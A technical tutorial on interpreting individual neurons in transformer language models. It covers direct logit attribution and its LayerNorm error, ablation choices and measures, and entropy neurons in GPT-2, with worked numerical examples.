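For GPT-2, a positive skew is enough to identify a prediction neuron, because its activations are almost never far below zero. A gated neuron in Llama or OLMo can have a large negative activation, in which case it promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list and suppresses those at the top. In OLMo-7B, neuron 30.10972 promotes the word "when", although the word is at the bottom of its list. The activations that Gerstner and Schütze found ranged from −6.14 to 2.67.

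The cosine between a neuron's gate weights and up weights can be used to guess the usual sign of its activation from the weights alone. An input that opens the gate tends to make the activation positive if the two vectors point in similar directions, and negative if they point in opposite directions. For neuron 30.10972 the cosine is −0.45, which correctly predicts a negative sign.

Neuron 29.4180 shows how the guess can fail. The word "there" is at the top of its list, but the cosine between its gate and up weights is −0.03. The rule uses only the cosine's sign, so it labels this a suppression neuron. In text, the strongest activation was +14.41, after "here or", where the next word was "there", so the neuron was promoting the right word. Gerstner and Schütze themselves describe the rule as not very trustworthy. A few prompts with known activations are a better guide to the sign.

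### Lists that mix several topics

A list with low kurtosis does not have to be noise. It may combine several small groups of tokens, each of which would be easy to recognise on its own. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to separate them. It searches for a direction v, close to w_out, whose own list has a high kurtosis, by minimising

1 − cos(w_out, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis(W_U v))

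where λ sets the balance between staying close to the neuron and finding a clear group. The method then masks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. A simpler procedure, which repeatedly takes the top tokens off the original list and masks them, did no better than chance in their comparison on Gemma 2.

The researchers tested the directions by inserting w_out into a prompt that leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it to put the vector into words. Removing one direction from w_out made the model produce that direction's top tokens 87% to 90% less often. Removing a different direction made those tokens 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with a wide spread. This is good evidence that the vector contains separable groups. The test does not measure how much the model's ordinary predictions depend on these groups, and a neuron cannot add them separately,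 because every activation adds the whole of w_out.

### Logits are relative

Even when a neuron has a single clear topic, the numbers in its effect list can mislead, because only differences between logits matter. An entry of +5 could mean strong promotion or none at all, depending on the other entries. The usual remedy, which Gurnee and colleagues applied, is to centre W_U by subtracting the average token vector from every token's vector, so that the entries of each neuron's list average zero. Centring changes the size of the entries and sometimes their sign, but not the order of the tokens or the list's variance, skew or kurtosis.

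Centring still does not turn logit effects into probability effects. If a neuron changes the logit of each token v by Δ_v, the change in the log probability of token t is

Δ log p_t = Δ_t − log Σ_v p_v exp(Δ_v)

where p_v is the probability of token v before the change. The second term depends on which tokens were already likely. Take three tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a neuron that adds 2, 1 and 0 to their logits. The neuron raises the second token's logit, but its probability falls from 0.30 to 0.15, because the likeliest token gained more. Centring would turn the three effects into 1, 0 and −1, and the second token would seem unaffected.

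For a particular prompt, it is therefore better to measure the difference between two logits, such as those of the correct token and its main alternative. Any constant added to every logit cancels in the subtraction, and the difference determines the odds between the two tokens.

### The error from a fixed normalisation scale

Direct logit attribution also treats the divisor s as a constant, although removing a component would change it. Baroni and colleagues measured the resulting error. If r is the final residual stream and c is what one component added to it, their two quantities are

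DE(c) = W_U LN(r) − W_U LN(r − c)

DLA(c) = W_U LN_cached(c)

DE is the direct effect, and LN_cached keeps the divisor from the original run. They then computed a normalised mean absolute error:

error = (mean of |DLA − DE| / mean of |DE|) × 100%

This formula gives the 49% error for GPT-2 Small and the zero error for the copy without LayerNorm. A control copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorms had an error of 58% (95% confidence interval 39% to 75%), so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the drop to zero. The interval overlaps widely with the original model's, so the rise from 49% to 58% may be due to chance.

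All three figures are averages over attention heads, not neurons. A little algebra shows when a neuron would have the same problem. Leaving out the constant β, and writing s′ for the divisor after the removal,

DE − DLA = W_U (r − c) × (1/s − 1/s′)

The error is the contribution of everything else in the residual stream, multiplied by the change in 1/s. It can be large even when the divisor changes only slightly. Suppose that, before division, the rest of the stream contributes 200 to the correct token's logit and the component contributes 5. The divisor is 10 with the component and 9.8 without it. The attribution is 5/10 = 0.5, but the direct effect is 205/10 − 200/9.8, or about 0.09. A 2% change in the divisor makes the estimate more than five times too high.

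The error is much smaller for a difference between two logits. If the rest of the stream contributes 190 to a rival token's logit and the component contributes nothing to it, removing the component changes the logit difference by 0.48, and the attribution is again 0.5. Baroni and colleagues measured the error only on the correct token's logit, so the 49% error they found may not apply to studies that use logit differences.

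A single neuron usually changes the divisor far less than a head does, which would explain why Stolfo and colleagues found a clear discrepancy only for entropy neurons.

Some researchers hold the divisor fixed on purpose. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that removing a component shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation enlarges the contributions of all the others. This can hide part of the effect of the removal and make the component seem less important than it was. Freezing the divisor isolates what the component itself added, and the resulting number is wrong only when someone uses it to predict what removal would do.

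### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

To get a model in which the attribution is exact, Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in every LayerNorm with a constant, its average over the tokens in a batch. The remaining operations are linear. Replacing all the LayerNorms at once damaged the model beyond repair, so they did it gradually during fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For GPT-2 Small, the schedule was:

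1. Fine-tune normally for 20 steps of about half a million tokens each.
2. Replace the LayerNorm before the first MLP block, train for two steps, replace the next one, and continue through all 12 layers.
3. Do the same for the inputs to the attention heads' queries and keys, which determine where a head looks, and then for the values, which determine what it copies. The values need three steps per layer instead of two.
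4. Replace the final LayerNorm at step 104 and continue training until step 300.

They also penalized differences in the final residual stream's standard deviation between token positions. An early version without this penalty worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models. The whole process took 1.5 GPU hours for GPT-2 Small and 26 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

Performance fell only slightly on most text. On a filtered sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of texts, the loss rose from 2.79 to 2.88 for GPT-2 Small and from 2.37 to 2.40 for GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered sample, the average loss of the XL copy was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, though the median loss hardly changed. The high average came from three sequences containing characters that were missing from the fine-tuning data, to which the model assigned extremely low probabilities.

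The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these particular models can perform comparably without it.

An attribution that is exact in the copy may not be exact in the original, because the fine-tuning also changed how the model works. In GPT-2 Medium, the norm of the residual stream at the first token reached about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stayed between roughly 300 and 500 without it. Entropy neurons, which act through LayerNorm, lost their effect. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the copies as stand-ins for the original models.

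### Early layers

Direct logit attribution also leaves out how later layers respond to a neuron. For a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Medium, there are 23 later layers. The estimate should therefore be less reliable for neurons farther from the output, but the evidence for this is indirect because Baroni and colleagues do not give a figure for each layer.

Avrahamy and colleagues tracked the kurtosis of OLMo-2-7B's output weights through training on 4 trillion tokens. The median started near zero, rose sharply early in training, and by the end was highest around layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers. Other model families showed a similar pattern. If most neurons in early layers do not write along the unembedding's token directions, their lists of promoted tokens will tend to look like noise, even if the neurons strongly affect later layers.

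Neurons in early layers can be easier to interpret with W_E, the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors, than with W_U. Gerstner and Schütze tried this on several neurons in layer 4 of OLMo-7B that fire on names of countries or products. For neuron 4.1940, which fires on "Philippines", the output list then included "Philippines" and "Manila". With W_U, neuron 4.5772, which fires on "Egypt", had appeared to predict the ending "ian", as in "Egyptian", but W_E gave "Egypt" for all three weight vectors. These neurons seem to add information about the current word for later layers to use. The sample was small and unsystematic, and Gerstner and Schütze describe most of these analyses as quick and dirty.

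Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so there is no choice to make. This may be why ROTATE worked about as well in an early layer of Gemma-2-2B-it as in a later one. ROTATE's descriptions of gate weights correctly identified what activates the neuron in 46% of cases in layer 4 and 47% in layer 18. However, this result only covers what the neurons detect, and the directions they write may still need several more layers to affect a prediction.

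### Output that a later component erases

Sometimes a later component removes what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream. The stream has a limited number of dimensions, and information that is useful in the middle of the model may interfere at the end. Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that models free up space by deleting such information. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found evidence of this in gelu-4l, a four-layer transformer. Some components consistently removed the output of earlier ones, and direct logit attribution gave misleading results in these cases.

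Suppose an early component adds a vector that would raise the logit of "Paris" by 3. Two layers later, an attention head detects this vector and adds its opposite at 90% strength, lowering the logit by 2.7. Direct logit attribution scores the early component +3 and the head −2.7, so they appear to be a strong promoter and a strong suppressor of "Paris". The sum of the scores, 0.3, is correct. But if one removed the early component, the head would no longer add the opposing vector, and the logit would fall by only 0.3. The attribution therefore overstates the early component's total effect tenfold.

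The large negative score is just as misleading. The head may have no particular connection with "Paris" and may erase whatever the early component writes, which could favour "Rome" on another prompt.

It is unclear how common such erasure is among neurons in larger models. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layers of gated models have weights suited to erasure, since they subtract a direction they detect. But one can't tell from the weights whether an earlier neuron wrote that direction, or whether the model had already used it. A pair of large scores with opposite signs on the same token may indicate erasure, but checking this requires changing the earlier component's output and recomputing the later layers.

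## Removing a neuron: zero, mean and other ablations

Ablation captures effects that weight norms and direct logit attribution miss, but the result depends on the replacement value, the measure of output change, and the texts used.

### The experiment step by step

1. Choose a set of texts, run the model on them, and save its probabilities at every position.
2. Choose a replacement value. Unless it is zero, compute it from the neuron's activations on a reference set, which may or may not be the same texts.
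3. Run the model again. At the neuron's layer, overwrite the activation with the replacement and let all later layers respond.
4. Compare the old and new probabilities at each position, and average the differences.
5. Repeat the test with randomly chosen neurons, to find out how much change an arbitrary removal causes.

In step 3, you can overwrite the activation at one position or at every position. If you overwrite it at every position, the prediction after the 100th token reflects up to 100 replacements, because attention heads carry the altered vectors to later positions.

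The random neurons in step 5 should come from the same layers as the neurons under study. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) drew random sets of matching size from all layers, and they list the layer mismatch as a limitation.

### Replacement values and the displacement they cause

The ablation formula from Stolfo and colleagues works for any replacement value, not just the mean:

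displacement = (n_new − n) × w_out

The table gives the displacement for a neuron whose mean activation is 2.0, on a token where its activation is 2.5. The values for resample and optimal ablation are invented for illustration.

| Ablation | New value | Displacement in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2.5 × w_out |
| Mean | the average activation n̄ | −0.5 × w_out |
| Resample | the activation on another, randomly drawn text (here 1.2) | −1.3 × w_out |
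| Optimal | the constant that changes the model's predictions least (here 1.8) | −0.7 × w_out |
| Clipping to the mean | the smaller of n and n̄ | −0.5 × w_out |

Zero ablation moves the residual stream five times as far as mean ablation here, although both are meant to remove the same neuron. Clipping gives the same result as mean ablation on this token, but it would do nothing on a token where the activation is 1.5, because it removes only the neuron's above-average activity. For a gated neuron that acts through negative activations, clipping would use the larger of n and n̄ instead.

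Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They define the constant as

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of KL(original prediction, prediction with n = a)

By definition, no constant does less damage than a* on the chosen data. They prove that random replacements independent of the input can't do less damage on average either. There is no formula for a*, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

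If σ is the standard deviation of the activation, the average squared change in activation is

zero: n̄² + σ²

mean: σ²

resample: 2σ²

With n̄ = 2.0 and σ = 0.5, these are 4.25, 0.25 and 0.5, so the typical displacement under zero ablation is about four times that under mean ablation. When n̄ is zero, the two ablations are identical. Comparing n̄ with σ is a quick way to predict whether the choice between them will matter.

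The mean gives the smallest average squared displacement of any constant, but not always the smallest change in predictions. For small changes, the KL divergence on text x is roughly ½ k(x)(a − n(x))², where k(x) measures how sensitive the prediction is to this neuron. Minimising the average gives

a* ≈ mean of k(x) n(x) / mean of k(x)

The optimal constant a* is therefore close to a weighted mean of the neuron's activations, with more weight on texts where predictions are more sensitive to the neuron. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in ten and 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is 1, but if predictions are four times as sensitive on the tokens where it fires, a* is about 3.1.

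### What each replacement tests

Zero ablation has the same effect as deleting the neuron from the model or setting w_out to zero, so it is the right test for pruning or for a permanent edit. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's average contribution and removes only the variation between tokens. The two methods can therefore give opposite but correct results for the always-active neurons that Katz and Belinkov found.

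Resample ablation gives later layers a value that the neuron takes on a different text. Counterfactual ablation is a more controlled version that takes the value from a matched prompt. For example, GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and the matched prompt has other names in the same places. The difference between the normal and ablated runs shows how much the neuron's response to those particular names matters. But someone has to design the pairs, and many behaviours have no obvious matched prompt. The replacement value also depends on the input, so it can keep some of the information that the ablation was supposed to remove.

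Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information that the neuron carried about the text. Spoofing inserts false information, which makes later layers process the text as if it were a different text or puts them in a state that never occurred in training. For example, if a neuron's activation is close to 2 everywhere except at the end of a sentence, where it falls to 0, zero ablation would signal the end of a sentence at every token. The damage could be large even if the model makes little use of the neuron's information.

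Zero can be an abnormal input for later layers because they were trained on a residual stream that normally contains about 2 × w_out from this neuron, which zero ablation removes. Li and Janson point out that zero would be a neutral value in a model trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. They add that dropout encourages redundancy, which would make single components harder to study.

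For many MLP neurons, however, zero is closer than the mean to the usual activation. For example, a GPT-2 neuron that rests at −0.1 on 95% of tokens and fires at 8 on the other 5% has a mean of about 0.3, a value it rarely takes. On the resting tokens, mean ablation changes the activation by 0.4, while zero ablation changes it by only 0.1.

In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) proposed peak ablation, which handles such cases. It sorts a neuron's activations into narrow bins and replaces each activation with the midpoint of the fullest bin, which would be about −0.1 here. The idea is that a neuron stays near a default value unless it detects something, and that moving it away from the default adds noise. Some of the neurons they plotted had two activation peaks, neither of them at zero, so the mean could fall in the gap between the peaks.

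Li and Janson argue that replacing a neuron's activation can rarely leave the layer's activations looking normal as a whole, because one can usually work out the original value almost exactly from the other neurons in the layer. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination that the model has never produced. They consider this harmless as long as later layers respond as they would to the original value.

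### The reference data behind a mean

The mean also depends on which texts are averaged. Suppose a neuron activates when a year is likely to come next, and its mean activation is 0.05 on web pages and 3 on a set of history questions. On a history question, replacing its activation with 0.05 removes the information that a year is likely. Replacing it with 3 keeps that information and removes only the differences between questions. If the activation is close to 3 on every question, replacing it with 3 will have almost no effect, however much the model relies on the neuron to answer the questions.

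Optimal ablation has the same limitation on a narrow task, because the best constant can supply the information that all the prompts share. In this case, zero ablation or a mean taken from general text would reveal the neuron's role.

Published studies compute the mean differently, so two results labelled "mean ablation" may come from rather different interventions. Li and Janson average over the task's own prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* computes a separate mean for each token position, over altered prompts with different correct answers. Using a separate mean for each position preserves anything the neuron does at a fixed place in a template.

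### Do the choices change the results?

Li and Janson tested one attention head or MLP block at a time in GPT-2 Small, on prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Since optimal ablation also removes all information about the input, they attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. By this measure, most of the damage from zero-ablating a typical component came from the replacement value, so zero ablation made the component look more important than it was.

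They also compared each method's ranking of the components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for mean, 0.828 for resample and 0.907 for optimal ablation. Zero ablation thus changed the order of the effects as well as their size. Judging by the two median ratios, resample ablation did nearly twice as much damage as mean ablation, but it ranked the components about equally well. The formulas for squared displacement predict a factor of two when the effects are small.

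Pochinkov and colleagues removed neurons inside attention heads, not MLP neurons. These are entries of the vector that a head assembles before its output matrix, and most of them average about zero. The researchers removed random neurons in steps of 10% until none were left, and measured the loss and the share of correct top predictions on 100,000 tokens. The results for Mistral 7B with half of the attention neurons ablated were:

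| Replacement | Correct top predictions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.1% | 1.89 |
| Peak | 51.3% | 2.35 |
| Mean | 49.7% | 2.43 |
| Zero | 48.0% | 2.49 |
| Resample (three versions) | 17.9% to 27.0% | 4.52 to 5.88 |

Peak, mean and zero ablation gave similar results, as expected for neurons whose activations are centred near zero. The poor result for resampling is weak evidence against the usual resampling method, because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. Peak ablation did not always perform best, and in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, it left the fewest correct predictions of the three constants when 90% of the neurons were ablated.

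Zero and mean ablation gave the most similar results in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025), which covers seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement. For each phenomenon, the researchers simultaneously removed the 1% of units that differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. These units were entries of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. The researchers measured the share of sentence pairs in which the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

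Across phenomena, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Kryvosheieva and colleagues attribute the difference to the mean activations, which had magnitudes of only about 0.00001 to 0.0001 in the five models with high correlations but were often clearly different from zero in GPT-2. They do not say how far Gemma's means were from zero.

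The near-perfect correlations are weak evidence that the choice of ablation doesn't matter, because mean ablation in those five models replaced the units with almost exactly zero, making it nearly identical to zero ablation. The researchers also describe the mean as covering all units in all layers. If they used one pooled mean, even a unit whose value is usually 5 would have been set near zero, and the comparison would not have tested ordinary mean ablation.

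The choice of ablation mattered more in the control experiment. Zero ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 points for the selected units and 1.68 points for random units. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82 points. The gap therefore shrank from about 6 points to 2, although the drop for the selected units hardly changed. Because the replacement value was so close to zero in five of the models, most of the extra damage from ablating random units probably came from Gemma and GPT-2.

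The most relevant comparison is in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which ablated MLP neurons, though in large sets. It used two gradient-based methods to select the neurons that mattered on at least half of a task's examples, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The accuracy drops from zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.86 for neurons selected by one method and 0.80 for those selected by the other. For neurons that mattered on at least 75% of examples, the correlations were 0.97 to 0.98.

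The main conclusions held under both zero and mean ablation. Ablating the selected sets reduced accuracy more than ablating random neurons. As a fraction of the model's original accuracy, this extra loss was 0.49 under both ablations for the first selection method, and 0.50 under zero but 0.45 under mean ablation for the second. Some individual results changed more, such as in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the second method's extra loss fell from 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.36 under mean ablation. Mean ablation also made the sets look more specific to their own task. With the first method, the gap between the damage from a task's own set and the damage from other tasks' sets grew from 29.4 to 36.1 points.

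*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) compared zero and mean ablation on weights instead of activations. The researchers damaged models to compare their errors with those of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In Gemma-3-1B-IT, they overwrote 75% or 100% of one weight matrix in a layer with either zeros or the matrix's mean. The KL divergences from the intact model under the two methods correlated at 0.85. The correlation with zeroing was lower when they used the mean of each row (0.79) or column (0.68). The mean of a whole matrix was again close to zero, and the norm of the replacement values was only 0.2% of the norm of the weights they replaced.

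None of these five comparisons ablated MLP neurons one at a time. The agreement in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* may partly reflect averaging over hundreds or thousands of neurons, most of which could have means near zero. For a single neuron, one can run both ablations if the mean n̄ is not small compared with the standard deviation σ. If only zero ablation has a large effect, the model depends on the neuron's constant contribution, or setting the neuron to zero disrupts later layers by giving them unusual input. A third run with the optimal constant shows how much of the damage a better constant avoids, though it cannot fully separate these explanations.

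### Choosing a measure

The change in loss requires a correct next token, which ordinary text supplies. The logit difference suits tasks with two competing answers. The KL divergence compares the full distributions before and after the ablation:

KL = Σ p log(p / p′)

It is never negative and can be computed without a correct answer. The change in entropy shows whether the model became more or less certain. One can also count how often the most likely token changes or measure how far accuracy falls.

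These measures can rank the same neurons differently. Suppose a model with a three-token vocabulary outputs logits 2, 1 and 0. Removing neuron A changes the logits to 4, 2 and 0, while removing neuron B changes them to 0.8, 1 and 0.

| Measure | Removing A | Removing B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss, if the first token is correct | −0.26 | +0.57 |
| Change in logit difference, first token minus second | +1.0 | −1.2 |
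| KL divergence | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Change in entropy | −0.39 | +0.19 |
| New top token | no | yes |

The two neurons are about equally important by KL divergence, but only B matters by changed predictions. The entropy shows that A had been making the model less confident, and the loss shows that removing A helps when the first token is correct.

Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, not with the correct tokens. This is suitable for finding out what the model uses, because an ablation that happens to correct a mistake still counts as a change. The loss on correct tokens is better for finding out whether a neuron improves the model.

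Accuracy and the number of changed predictions are affected only when the model's top prediction changes, so they miss most effects of single neurons. If removing a neuron reduces the gap between the top two logits from 3 to 2.8, the prediction stays the same. These measures work better for large sets of neurons, or for a behaviour that clearly either occurs or doesn't, such as a repetition loop.

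### Signed and absolute averages

Stolfo and colleagues averaged absolute changes in the loss so that helpful and harmful effects would not cancel out. These effects partly cancel for any neuron that changes the predictions. Removing neuron A changes the loss by −0.26, +0.74 or +1.74, depending on which of the three tokens comes next. If the model's original probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 are accurate, the average change is 0.16, which is the KL divergence, and the average absolute change is 0.51.

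The two averages differ by a much larger factor when the effect is weaker. If removing A added only 0.2 and 0.1 to the first two logits instead of 2 and 1, the signed average would be 0.002 and the absolute average 0.056. The signed average shrinks roughly with the square of the effect, while the absolute average shrinks in proportion to it. A search based on the average loss alone can therefore miss a neuron that slightly changes nearly every prediction.

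An absolute average is positive for any neuron that has any effect, so it means little without the scores of comparable, randomly chosen neurons. It also doesn't distinguish a neuron that helps the model from one that harms it, so it is best to report the signed average too. A large absolute average with a signed average near zero suggests that the neuron helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

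One can then look for what those tokens have in common. Liu and colleagues tested whether the change in loss was larger for texts that people rated as more like a story. When they set 4,157 selected neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to zero, the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.01 for random sets of the same size. Averaging the change in loss over all texts would have hidden this pattern.

### The first token and the size of the sample

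Liu and colleagues leave the first position unablated, because many attention heads rely on the unusually large activations there and an ablation would mainly measure damage to that mechanism. This is a sensible default for questions about ordinary text. The mean should then exclude the first token too. In a 500-token text, an activation of 1,000 on the first token would by itself add 2 to the neuron's mean. One can ablate the neuron separately at the first token to find out whether it acts through that token.

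The number of tokens needed depends on the size of the effect and on the measure. For small effects in a model with accurate probabilities, the standard deviation of the loss change is about √(2 × KL). To estimate the average change with a standard error of a fraction r of its value, one needs roughly

N ≈ 2 / (r² × KL)

At r = 10%, the weaker version of neuron A, with a KL divergence of 0.002, requires about 100,000 tokens, and an effect of 0.0001 requires 2 million. Measuring the KL divergence directly takes fewer tokens, because it averages over all possible next tokens at each position instead of using only the one that occurred.

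The formula treats tokens as independent, but tokens from the same document are often similar, so the real requirement is higher. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole documents. Accuracy on a small test set is also coarse. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* evaluated each task on 200 held-out prompts, so one changed answer shifts accuracy by half a percentage point. This is precise enough to measure sets of neurons whose removal lowers accuracy by tens of points, but not to detect a neuron whose removal changes one answer in a thousand.

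A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 would be active only about ten times in 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. For neurons that fire this rarely, it is more efficient to collect passages on which they fire, measure the effect of ablation there, and report separately how common such passages are.

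## Entropy neurons: large weights, little direct effect, large ablation effect

Entropy neurons are a few neurons in the last layer that have large weight norms and large effects when ablated, but almost no direct logit attribution. They change the divisor in the final normalisation, which makes the model more or less confident with little effect on which token it ranks first. Direct logit attribution does not measure this effect because it holds the divisor fixed.

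### Screening by norm and logit variance

Gurnee and colleagues came across neuron 23.945 in a norm ranking, where nothing but its unusually even effect on the logits set it apart. A systematic search therefore combines the norm with a measure of evenness, which Stolfo and colleagues call LogitVar:

LogitVar(w_out) = variance over all tokens t of (u_t · w_out) / (‖u_t‖ × ‖w_out‖)

Here u_t is the row of W_U for token t. Each fraction is the cosine between the neuron's output weights and one token's vector. If the cosines are nearly equal, the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output.

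In GPT-2 Small, an entropy neuron should have a LogitVar far below 1/768, or about 0.0013. The average LogitVar over 768 perpendicular directions cannot exceed that value, because each token's squared cosines with those directions add up to 1.

Because LogitVar divides by ‖w_out‖, a neuron with tiny weights can score as low as one with very large weights. Requiring a large norm excludes neurons with tiny weights, and requiring a low LogitVar excludes those whose large weights promote or suppress particular tokens.

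Researchers have combined the weight norm and LogitVar in different ways. Stolfo's team picked six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small with a substantial norm and a particularly low LogitVar. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues kept the 25% of last-layer neurons with the largest norms and took the ten with the lowest LogitVar. This rule returns ten neurons even for a model with no entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues ranked neurons by ‖w_out‖ / LogitVar. This ratio can favour neurons with small norms, since LogitVar can vary much more than the norm. For example, a neuron with a norm of 1 and a LogitVar of 0.00001 scores 100,000, while one with a norm of 4 and a LogitVar of 0.0001 scores 40,000.

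### Neuron 23.945 and its opposite

Gurnee and colleagues tested neuron 23.945 by fixing its activation at various values. At larger values, the divisor in the final normalisation and the entropy of the prediction both rose sharply, but the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. The loss went up if the model had been too unsure and down if it had been too confident. The effect resembles raising the temperature, the number that divides all logits before the softmax.

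For comparison, they ran the same test on 20 random neurons from the last two layers, excluding the 10% with the largest norms and the 10% with the lowest logit variance. The random neurons changed the divisor much less, but their smaller norms alone could explain this. A control group with equally large norms and ordinary logit variance would have separated the effects of the two properties.

They also found a neuron with the opposite effect, 22.2882, which has a large norm too. The cosine between its output weights and those of 23.945 is −0.886, so the two write in nearly opposite directions. Raising the activation of 22.2882 lowered the divisor and the average entropy. GPT-2 Small has a pair with an even stronger contrast. The researchers suggested that the model may reserve one or more residual stream directions for its overall uncertainty.

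A formula for the length of a sum helps to explain the pair. If x is the residual stream after mean subtraction, its length is proportional to LayerNorm's divisor (ignoring ε), and adding a times w changes that length according to

‖x + a w‖² = ‖x‖² + 2a (x · w) + a²‖w‖²

For positive a, the sum can be shorter than x only if x · w is negative, meaning the stream already points partly opposite to w. Neuron 22.2882 could therefore lower the divisor by cancelling what other components had written along the direction of 23.945. Because this neuron is in the second-last layer, the last layer's output may also have changed in response.

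In some cases, raising the activation of 23.945 lowered the entropy, which Gurnee's team took as a sign that the true mechanism may be more complicated. The same formula may explain this. If the stream already points opposite to the neuron's output, the output cancels part of the stream before it starts to lengthen it, so entropy would fall at first. Gurnee's team did not test this explanation. They cautioned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value does not establish that the model uses it to regulate uncertainty in ordinary text.

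### A worked example with two logits

A toy model with two tokens and three entries in its residual stream is enough to reproduce the disagreement between attribution and ablation. Let the two logits be the first two entries of

6x / ‖x‖

and let x = (4, 2, 4). The length of x is 6, so the logits are 4 and 2. Suppose that one neuron supplied the vector (0, 0, 4). The third entry never becomes a logit, so the neuron's direct logit attribution is zero for both tokens. Zeroing the neuron leaves x = (4, 2, 0), whose length is 4.47.

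| Quantity | With the neuron | Neuron zeroed, divisor kept | Neuron zeroed, divisor recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of x used as divisor | 6 | 6 | 4.47 |
| Logits | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 5.37 and 2.68 |
| Probability of the first token | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Entropy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Loss if the first token is correct | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Loss if the second token is correct | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.75 |

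The middle column is the frozen-norm effect, which is zero. The last column is the direct effect, which comes entirely from the smaller divisor.

Such a neuron raises the loss by 0.06 when the first token is correct and lowers it by 0.62 when the second one is. It therefore lowers the average loss if the second token is correct more than about 9% of the time. Without the neuron, the model gives that token a probability of only 6%, so the neuron helps when the model would otherwise be overconfident.

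An entropy neuron also needs a long output vector. If its contribution has length a and is perpendicular to the rest of the stream r, it multiplies the divisor by

√(1 + a² / ‖r‖²)

In the example, a² is 16 and ‖r‖² is 20, so the divisor grows by 34%. Halving the neuron's output to (0, 0, 2) would reduce the growth to 10%. For short output vectors, the effect shrinks with the square of the length, so a small neuron of this type has almost no effect.

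A contribution of (0, 0, −4) would lengthen the stream as much as (0, 0, 4). So the sign of the activation, which determines what a gated neuron in Llama promotes, doesn't affect the resulting length unless the stream already has a component along w_out.

### Ablation with and without a frozen divisor

Stolfo and colleagues made this comparison on GPT-2 Small with mean ablation, using 25,600 tokens of C4 (a public collection of web text). Freezing the divisor substantially reduced the effect of ablating the six entropy neurons, but not the effect of ablating the 100 random ones.

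The total effects are also evidence against Katz and Belinkov's guess that neurons of this kind add a roughly constant bias. If that were all they did, mean ablation would have changed almost nothing.

To compare all neurons in a layer, Stolfo's team computed

share through the normalisation = 1 − frozen-norm effect / total effect

They preferred this share to the change in loss caused by the changed divisor alone, because that change can also be large for a neuron that strongly boosts one token and has a large output weight norm. The share identifies neurons whose effect with the norm frozen is small relative to their total effect.

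This share is not a true percentage, because it can be negative. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.3 through the logits and lowers it by 0.2 through the divisor, the total effect is 0.1, the frozen-norm effect is 0.3, and the formula gives −200%. A neuron with a negligible total effect can also have a share near 100%, so the share needs to be read together with the total effect.

### The effective null space

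Since GPT-2 Small's unembedding produces far more numbers than it takes in, one would expect a long vector in any direction to change some logits noticeably. To find out why entropy neurons are an exception, Stolfo and colleagues used the singular value decomposition

W_U = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are 768 perpendicular directions in the residual stream. Each has a singular value in Σ, which is the length of the output when W_U multiplies a unit vector in that direction. Sorted from largest to smallest, the singular values of GPT-2 Small drop sharply to nearly zero around number 755, so about a dozen directions have almost no effect on the logits. These directions form the effective null space, which is only "effective" because their singular values are very small but not exactly zero. LayerNorm's mean subtraction can account for at most one of them, so the rest must come from training.

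The output weights of all six entropy neurons lay almost entirely in this space. The fraction of a neuron's norm that falls there is

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

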